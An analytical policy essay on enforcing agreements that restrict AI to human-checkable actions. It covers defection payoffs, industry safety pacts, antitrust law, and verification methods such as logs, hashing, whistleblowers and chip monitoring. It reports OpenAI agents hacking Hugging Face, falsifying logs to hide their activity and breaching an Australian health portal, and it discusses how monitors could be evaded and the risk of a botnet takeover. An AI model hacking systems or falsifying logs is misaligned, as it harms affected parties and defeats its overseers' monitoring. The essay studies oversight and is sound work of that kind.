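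But the weight must also reflect the chance that the competition will end. If a firm would otherwise use a weight of 0.95 but sees a 30% chance each year that someone will win the race outright, its weight falls to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is slightly too low. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes President Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Executives who believe that have little reason to protect an agreement for the sake of later profits.

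The calculation also assumes that the rival discovers the defection after one year. A firm that hides it for longer collects $10 million each year until the rival finds out. The table shows what defecting is worth at a weight of 0.9, at which holding back is worth $60 million.

| The rival finds out after | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $46.0 million |
| 2 years | $51.4 million |
| 3 years | $56.3 million |
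| 4 years | $60.6 million |

The rival therefore has to discover a breach within three years. A less patient firm needs closer monitoring. If a 20% yearly chance that the race ends lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.76, the rival would have to discover a breach within one year.

Even quick discovery won't deter a company that can keep its lead afterwards. Suppose a company designs a much better model using AI that nobody can check, and still earns $7 million a year after its rival retaliates, which is more than it would have earned by keeping the agreement. Breaking the agreement is then profitable however soon the rival finds out. This is a bigger danger for AI research than for payroll software, because each model can help to build the next.

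If the firms carry out the threat, they expose outsiders to $20 million of expected harm a year, which is what the agreement was supposed to prevent. And if retaliation is permanent, one false accusation ends the agreement. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement has about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. A milder threat of three years of retaliation is enough to make defection unprofitable, at a weight of 0.9 and with discovery after a year.

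A financial penalty would work better. Each firm could deposit $5 million with a third party and lose it if evaluators found a breach. Losing that sum a year from now costs the firm $4.5 million in today's terms, more than the $4 million it gains by defecting, and its rival can go on holding back. But a court would have to enforce the deposit, and courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law.

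Enough of the industry also has to take part. If a third company stays out and takes customers from both firms, their profits under the agreement could fall below the $4 million they would earn without it.

### Why a breach inside a company is harder to see

A company can buy a rival's product and test it. If the rival sells AI-written grid software that no engineer can follow, some customer will probably notice and complain. But customers don't see what the rival's AI does in its own research department. The only outward sign may be a better model a year later, which could equally come from more chips or a good idea.

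A company may not know that its own AI has breached an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's agents had access to their message board for months, but the company discovered this only after the agents had hacked Hugging Face. A rival with no access to OpenAI's systems could hardly have found out sooner. Companies would also have to agree on whether a breach counts as defection when the company responsible hasn't noticed it, because if it doesn't, they have a reason not to look for breaches.

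### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a way to see what happens inside AI companies. Amodei wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

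His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They would report incidents, assess how the company trains its models and find out whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
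- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to monitor.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have a desk, a badge and a company computer, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae points out that this lets others see what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on someone else.

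Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself, and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators with similar access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the plan within hours.

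### What would carry over to a verifiable-only rule

Amodei's plan is about the pace of development and does not require that people be able to check what an AI does. A company could train its models slowly and still let them rewrite its software without anyone reading the changes. A company could also advance quickly in mathematics, where the Lean proof checker can confirm each proof, without breaking a rule that limits AI to actions people can check.

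The evaluators would transfer best to an agreement between AI companies. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and logs could plant faults in its review queue, count how many its reviewers caught, and see how many changes each person approved in an hour. If this exposed a breach in one year instead of four, the value of defecting in the earlier table would fall from $60.6 million to $46 million.

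Limits on speed would be a less useful model for agreements to keep AI to actions people can check. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what a pacing agreement might restrict, including the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI. An evaluator can measure computing power, but whether a reviewer understood a change is a matter of judgement, which gives rivals more to argue about.

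In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from producing its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Reviewers could use the time to work out what the model had done, but the company could also let the period pass without checking anything.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes an older scheme that might fit better. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. Nobody resumes until the model meets a safety threshold. Companies could pause together in the same way if one of them found that its reviewers missed most planted faults in, say, AI-written changes to training software. In the two-firm example, a firm that stops alone drops from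 $4 million to $2 million. If its discovery also stops its rival, both rise to $6 million, so neither has the usual reason to hide a bad result. The rival would still need to believe the result, and might suspect a trick to slow it down.

Evaluators also need independence and a way to get their findings acted on. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. According to a hostile opinion piece, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An average of $200 million a year would give Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

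But Anthropic did give something up in the first step. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that the commitment is credible because it takes money, secrecy and managers' freedom away from the company. The second and third steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so a company could ask for them out of self-interest. Il Foglio adds that in any other industry, people would call such an announcement by three rivals a cartel.

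### Why a safety pact can look like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

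A pact to withhold AI products could count as a restriction on output, because the companies would be agreeing to sell fewer or worse products than they could. Holland & Knight warns that once a court classifies an agreement that way, even a good safety justification is unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public.

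The two-firm example shows why a court might be suspicious of such a pact. By agreeing to hold back, the firms raise their combined profit from $8 million to $12 million, partly because customers no longer get lower prices. The pact also spares strangers $20 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worth having on the whole, but antitrust law mainly protects customers.

Holland & Knight contrasts companies that agree to slow down together with companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetable. A pact to limit AI to actions people can check might do better in court than a pact to slow down, because it resembles an ordinary product standard, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason. For example, companies could agree that a qualified engineer must be able to check any AI-written change to a power grid. They could then sell a product as soon as someone learned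 how to check it. The pact would look more like a cartel if the companies left "checkable" vague or used the standard to shut out a smaller rival.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages (three times the loss) and a court order against the agreement.

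The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the consumers argue shows he knew the risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers present this as evidence of intent.

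The consumers' case depends on whether the companies made an agreement and what it restricted. The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. If they had to prove that, the companies could cite Hugging Face in their defense. Publicly supporting an essay may fall well short of making an agreement, since each company could have decided on its own that slowing down was wise. But the suit gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less to each other, and the threat of treble damages could deter useful talks even if the consumers lose.

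### A waiver, guidance or a government standard

A waiver would let the companies talk, and perhaps agree on limits, without breaking antitrust law. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Trump responded to the essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

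Congress could limit the danger by allowing talks only about named subjects, such as how to test reviewers, with an official in the room and a published record. The waiver could also expire after two years. It would only permit an agreement. A company could still refuse to sign, or sign and then break the agreement, so the agreement would still have to meet the two-thirds condition.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be faster, because it needs no vote in Congress. The agencies could say that they don't object to companies sharing incident reports or methods for planting faults, but do object to companies agreeing on release dates. That would help careful companies, though private plaintiffs like the four consumers could still sue. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance, as the CFPB did with its circular on unexplainable credit refusals.

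If the government set the standard, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, because the law would bind all of them, including any that didn't want to take part. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all the leading US developers is the most effective way to control the pace, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise treats the timing of more capable AI as something for national or international regulation to control.

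A standard is therefore the strongest of the three options, but also the slowest, for the same reasons that have delayed licensing. The other two are more useful as preparation. Under guidance, companies could learn now which tests of reviewers work, and Congress could later write the best ones into law. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully impose on each other.

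### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The companies have already signed two joint documents. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

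Each company that signs the accord promises to control what its models do during training and deployment, including by preventing them from hacking into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor must each check whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board must receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signers will also meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

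The accord's central principle, as IANS quotes it, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". No company promises to hold back if the others do. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might still face action from the commission or its own shareholders. A company that had an auditor but told it little would be at less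 risk.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Nine countries and nine companies signed it, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries include France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed as signatories.

Parts of the agreement would suit a rule that limits AI to actions people can check. Developers promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report a breach inside a company. The signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. If one of those authorities recognised a standard for checkable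 actions, the companies would already have promised to follow it, perhaps before any law required them to.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power.

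| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What developers promise | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms and some outside evaluation |
| Who monitors them | The company's own team and board, and its auditor | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| What a breach costs | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |
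| Must people be able to check what the AI does? | No | No |

Neither document changes the payoffs much. In the two-firm example, a lone defector still gains $4 million a year unless bad publicity costs it more than that. The documents could make a later agreement easier to monitor, since auditors and whistleblowers can expose breaches sooner. But an auditor who reports only to the company's board doesn't help a rival decide whether to keep holding back.

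### What the companies' own policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where it confirms that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

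In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry. It never promised to follow them alone, so it has no need to relax them if a rival ignores them. Its conditional commitments take effect only if it is confident that rivals are matching them.

Both policies make some protections depend on what rivals do, but neither lets a company drop all its protections when a rival does. OpenAI's clause sets a high standard that the company can lower to a limited extent, while Anthropic's sets a lower standard that rises if others join. Both policies deal with dangerous capabilities and severe risks, and a company could follow either one and still deploy AI whose actions nobody can check.

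Clauses like these can support an agreement, because a rival has less reason to defect if it knows there will be consequences. They work poorly for internal deployment, because OpenAI has to confirm what a rival did before it responds, and it may have no way to learn how the rival uses an unreleased model.

Anthropic's conditional commitments carry the opposite risk, that every company waits for the others to go first. If each firm in the two-firm example promises to hold back once the other does, they could go on earning $4 million forever. They could avoid this by agreeing on a starting date and letting evaluators into both companies beforehand.

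## How could a breach be detected, within a country and between countries?

A company that promises to hold back once its rivals have done so needs to find out whether they have kept their word. A regulator likewise needs to find out whether companies are obeying the law. The smaller the penalty, the more often monitoring has to catch breaches, because a company that is rarely caught can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business.

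### How large the fine would have to be

In the running example, a firm gains $4 million a year from unchecked deployment. If inspectors have a 5% chance of catching it in any year, the fine must exceed $80 million to deter it.

State fines are far smaller. If each year counted as one violation, the firm would pay at most $1 million in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, so it would profit even if inspectors caught it every year. The EU's limit for a large company is 3% of worldwide revenue. With a 5% chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter only gains below 0.15% of revenue. To deter a company that gained 1% of its revenue from unchecked deployment, inspectors would need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it. None of these laws bans unchecked deployment, so a legislature would have to create the offence as well as raise the fine.

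Better records could reduce the fine needed to deter a breach. Suppose companies must keep their logs for ten years, and each yearly inspection has a separate 5% chance of exposing any breach still in the logs. A breach then has about a 40% chance of eventually being discovered, and a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

Inspectors also make mistakes, which matter more as fines grow. Suppose 50 firms out of 1,000 break the rule, and a monitoring method flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest firms. It would flag 40 guilty firms and about 48 innocent ones. A regulator could use such a method to decide which firms to investigate, but not to decide which ones to fine.

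### What an inspector can see

An inspector at the grid company could count the chips in its server room, read the electricity meter and identify the version of the AI model. The action log might show that the AI proposed a software rewrite at 10:02 and that an engineer approved it at 10:31. All of these findings could be accurate even if the engineer had no idea what the new software would do.

The rule is about whether anyone could and did establish the consequences of the software rewrite, and no instrument measures that. The regulator would have to make companies produce evidence, for example by requiring the engineer to record a forecast and the results of independent tests before the software goes live.

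Approval logs are better evidence of a breach than of compliance. If an engineer approved 5,000 lines of code in four seconds, the log shows that nobody reviewed them. If the approval took two hours, the engineer may have studied the code or been doing something else.

### Logs, second reviews and whistleblowers

A company could rewrite its logs after something went wrong, and an AI could do the same. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. To reveal any later changes, the company could send the regulator a hash of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the contents. An altered log would no longer match the code the regulator held.

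A hash doesn't help if an entry was false from the start or was never made. Inspectors could find missing entries by comparing the log with outside evidence. If the grid's software contains 212 changes and the log lists 205, seven changes bypassed review. False entries are harder to find, because an engineer can paste in a forecast that the AI wrote, and that forecast may be very accurate.

Independent experts could review a random sample of approved actions. If they could not establish what an action would do, it was probably uncheckable. If 5% of a company's approved actions are uncheckable, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one action in 1,000 is uncheckable, the same sample has about a 6% chance, and the experts would need to review about 3,000 actions to reach 95%. The regulator should therefore sample the actions that could do most harm more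 heavily. It should sample whole projects as well as single steps.

A second review shows whether someone could have checked the action, but the original reviewer may still have approved it without reading it. Planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them and questioning reviewers about what they approved would help detect this, as would a colleague willing to report it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to protect an employee who reports a breach, even from a hostile government. The company would regularly send all relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. The employees could read the parts of the company's declarations that concern their own work and say whether they were true. To protect trade secrets, both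 sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose.

Paying whistleblowers could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the fines that their tips lead to. That would be $8 million to $24 million from an $80 million fine, but at most $300,000 from New York's $1 million fine, which might not make up for a lost career.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but perhaps three people know how carefully a company reviews one kind of software change. They may see nothing to report, because a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes a day can sincerely believe they are checking them. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of potential witnesses.

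Suppose logs, second reviews and whistleblowers each had a 20% chance of exposing a breach in a given year. If the three worked independently, the chance that at least one would expose the breach would be about 49%, and a fine of just over $8 million would deter the firm. But a firm that kept a project off the logs and gave it to a few loyal employees might evade all three.

### Six layers of monitoring

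Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, used published research and 18 interviews with experts to study how states could confirm that a rival is obeying an agreement on AI. They consider rules about the models, data and code that developers use on a large scale, meaning on thousands of AI chips running for several months. One such rule might require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

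A state would first declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. The monitors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large data centres that the state has not declared.

A cheat needs to defeat the monitors on only one of these four, so the system is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. To reduce that risk, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could cover all four.

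The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip would start only with approved basic software, which would sign a certificate recording which model and data produced a result. A related feature lets an inspector run tests on a model without seeing its contents. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

The second and third layers put monitoring equipment outside the chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of that work on their own computers to see whether the results matched. Sensors would measure things such as electrical power. If the data centre used much more power than the declared work should need, it might be doing something else as well.

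The other three layers depend on people. They are whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it still needs | Use for a verifiable-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model, data and code produced a result | Chips that resist tampering, and ways to recognise disguised work | Makes action logs harder to fake |
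| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Trusted devices, methods of analysis and, for full coverage, redesigned hardware | Makes action logs harder to fake |
| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Better estimates of what honest work uses, and defences against faked work | Very little |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about | Little new technology, but protection for employees | Can expose approvals without checking |
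| Interviews | Contradictions between employees and declarations | Little new technology, but skilled interviewers | Can test whether reviewers understood what they approved |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and hidden sites | Spies or intercepted messages, and a way to convince other states | Can expose a policy of not checking, but rarely one careless approval |

Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Hardware security has a mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Fixing a flaw could also mean replacing the chips, and four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

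The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. Nobody knows how reliable they would be against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely.

### Which rules the layers could support

Sensors and chip counts suit a limit on computing power because they measure roughly what the limit restricts. Chip certificates and network taps suit a rule that allows only approved models because they could show which model produced an output. Monitoring either rule doesn't require finding out what anyone understood.

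Under a verifiable-only rule, the technical layers could at best protect the records. Baker and colleagues describe chips that block work that breaks the rules. Such a chip might block an agent from running until a reviewer had signed its plan, but a careless reviewer would sign without checking it. Whistleblowers and interviews are more useful because they can reveal what the reviewer did before signing.

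Small breaches would also be hard to detect. An AI might rewrite the grid's software on one server in an afternoon, whereas Baker and colleagues have in mind the use of thousands of chips over several months. They think only the chip features and network taps might work for small-scale use of a powerful model. Such use would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and too few people would know about it for whistleblowers or interviews to be reliable.

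### Chips that nobody has declared

Monitors also have to find data centres that a state is hiding. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how much harder this gets as the sites get smaller. They measure size by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, needed to match a site's computing power.

A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container.

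These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Records identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitors could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

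They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because few companies can make them. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so a dangerous project may eventually fit into a site too small to find.

### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see internal deployment, so regulators can't independently tell which systems a company is using, what those systems can do or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

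Evaluators with lasting access to the company's offices could fill part of this gap, but the company could still keep a project away from them. A record of how the company uses its chips would make a project harder to hide. If a lab has 100,000 chips and its declared projects account for 80,000, the evaluators can ask about the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking whether the declared uses are plausible. For example, a leading AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would warrant a visit.

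This works best for large training runs. An AI that redesigns the lab's training software may use very little computing, and the lab would honestly list it under "research". To detect this, evaluators would have to read samples of the changes and question the people who approved them.

### Small operators and open-weight models

Small companies are easier for inspectors to enter than a secretive lab, but there are far more of them. If 50,000 small firms use AI agents and a regulator inspects 250 of them a year, each firm has a 0.5% chance of being inspected that year. Even if every inspection found every breach, it would take a fine of more than $4 million to deter a firm that saved $20,000 a year by not checking its agents' actions, and many small firms couldn't pay that much.

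Monitoring the services that many firms use would be more practical. A developer that runs a model on its own servers for thousands of customers could keep their action logs, and a payment network could refuse large transfers that lack a review record. But central logs would contain private data, such as patients' records. Keeping only a random sample, or deleting logs after a few days, would reduce the privacy risk but make it harder for inspectors to find old breaches.

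Open-weight models remove the developer from this arrangement, because anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware without the developer's logs or safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies. This is also a problem between countries. Chinese companies want their open models widely used abroad, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants American companies to release more of them.

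A regulator could instead apply the rule where an action takes effect, for example by requiring a grid company to hold a licence before it installs AI-written software. This would do little to deter an individual who uses an open model for hacking, since that person has no licence that the regulator could revoke.

One advantage of open weights for monitoring is that an inspector can download the same model and rerun a logged request. This should give the same output if the operator has recorded all the settings, so it would expose a false log entry about what the model produced. It would not show whether anyone checked that output.

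### Armies and intelligence services

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Perhaps no state would accept a rule limiting AI to checkable actions without a similar exemption, but a company could then move its least checkable work into a defence contract. Within a country, inspectors with security clearance could test military reviewers and report to a parliamentary committee in closed session.

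Breaches are much harder to detect between countries. To show that its officers check an AI's choice of targets, an army might have to reveal the targets, its sensors and how quickly it can strike. A rival that saw only an empty log could not tell whether the army had obeyed the rule or hidden a breach.

States can still make narrower promises. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country got a way to monitor the other.

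### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how badly an unmonitored promise can fail. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

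The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove them wrong. Western governments got a detailed account of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

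That account came 14 years after the convention took effect, whereas the agreement in the earlier example of two firms held only if a rival discovered a breach within about three years. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet programme, so a large workforce doesn't guarantee an early whistleblower, at least in a police state.

The lack of monitoring also made it harder for an honest state to reassure its rival. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed, until he toured American sites in 1991, that the United States had its own secret programme.

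The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was easier to monitor because it banned objects that inspectors could count. The United States and the Soviet Union declared where they kept their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. American inspectors also watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

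Even that success depended on continued monitoring. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

A limit on AI chips would resemble the missile treaty, although chips are smaller and have many more peaceful uses. A verifiable-only rule is closer to the biological convention, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same chips running the same model can do work that people have checked or haven't. But an AI agreement could require states to keep records of each review from the start, while the biological convention never required such records for laboratory work.

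Recent proposals borrow from nuclear arms treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that agreements from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and banned interference with that monitoring. It also suggests international search warrants, possibly issued by a judge whose appointment the host country has approved.

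*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would offer whistleblowers asylum and void contracts that forbid them to speak. A state could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve it by consensus. If the accused state or an ally had a seat on the council, it might block the inspection, as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council.

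### What the United States, China and the UN want

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His adviser David Sacks had said of an agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported.

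In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is close to the aim of a verifiable-only rule, but exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to use them. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

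Xi used warmer language at his meeting with Trump that day, calling for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He had earlier called for laws, technological monitoring and early-warning systems. None of these statements commits China to admitting foreign inspectors, and Sacks says China has already rejected slowing the most advanced AI.

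The incident channel could help both governments during a crisis, but they haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel also wouldn't reveal unchecked deployment that hadn't yet caused an incident.

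UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with shared safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN can't impose such a framework on the United States or China.

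### What a state would risk by complying alone

The United States would risk its lead. Suppose it is one year ahead and the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If a verifiable-only rule slowed American progress by a quarter, China would catch up in about four years, or in two if the rule halved American progress. The gap could close faster if Chinese companies used uncheckable AI to speed up their own research. Still, the United States could try the rule for a year and drop it if China didn't follow.

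China would start with less access to advanced chips, so restraint would make it harder for it to catch up. Inspections would also be risky for China, because inspectors who counted its chips could learn how its companies had got around US chip rules. The United States tightened those rules in November to stop smuggling and to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

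Baker and colleagues add that a state acting alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same dangers from other countries' AI. This objection is strong for AI research, cyberattacks and weapons, but much weaker for the grid company, because a blackout harms the people that grid serves. A government that made its power companies and hospitals check what their AI does would protect its citizens even if no other country did the same.

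Countries without leading AI developers have less to lose in the AI race, but they can't protect themselves just by regulating their own companies. Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA. An Australian rule on how Australian companies use AI would not have stopped an agent that OpenAI was running elsewhere.
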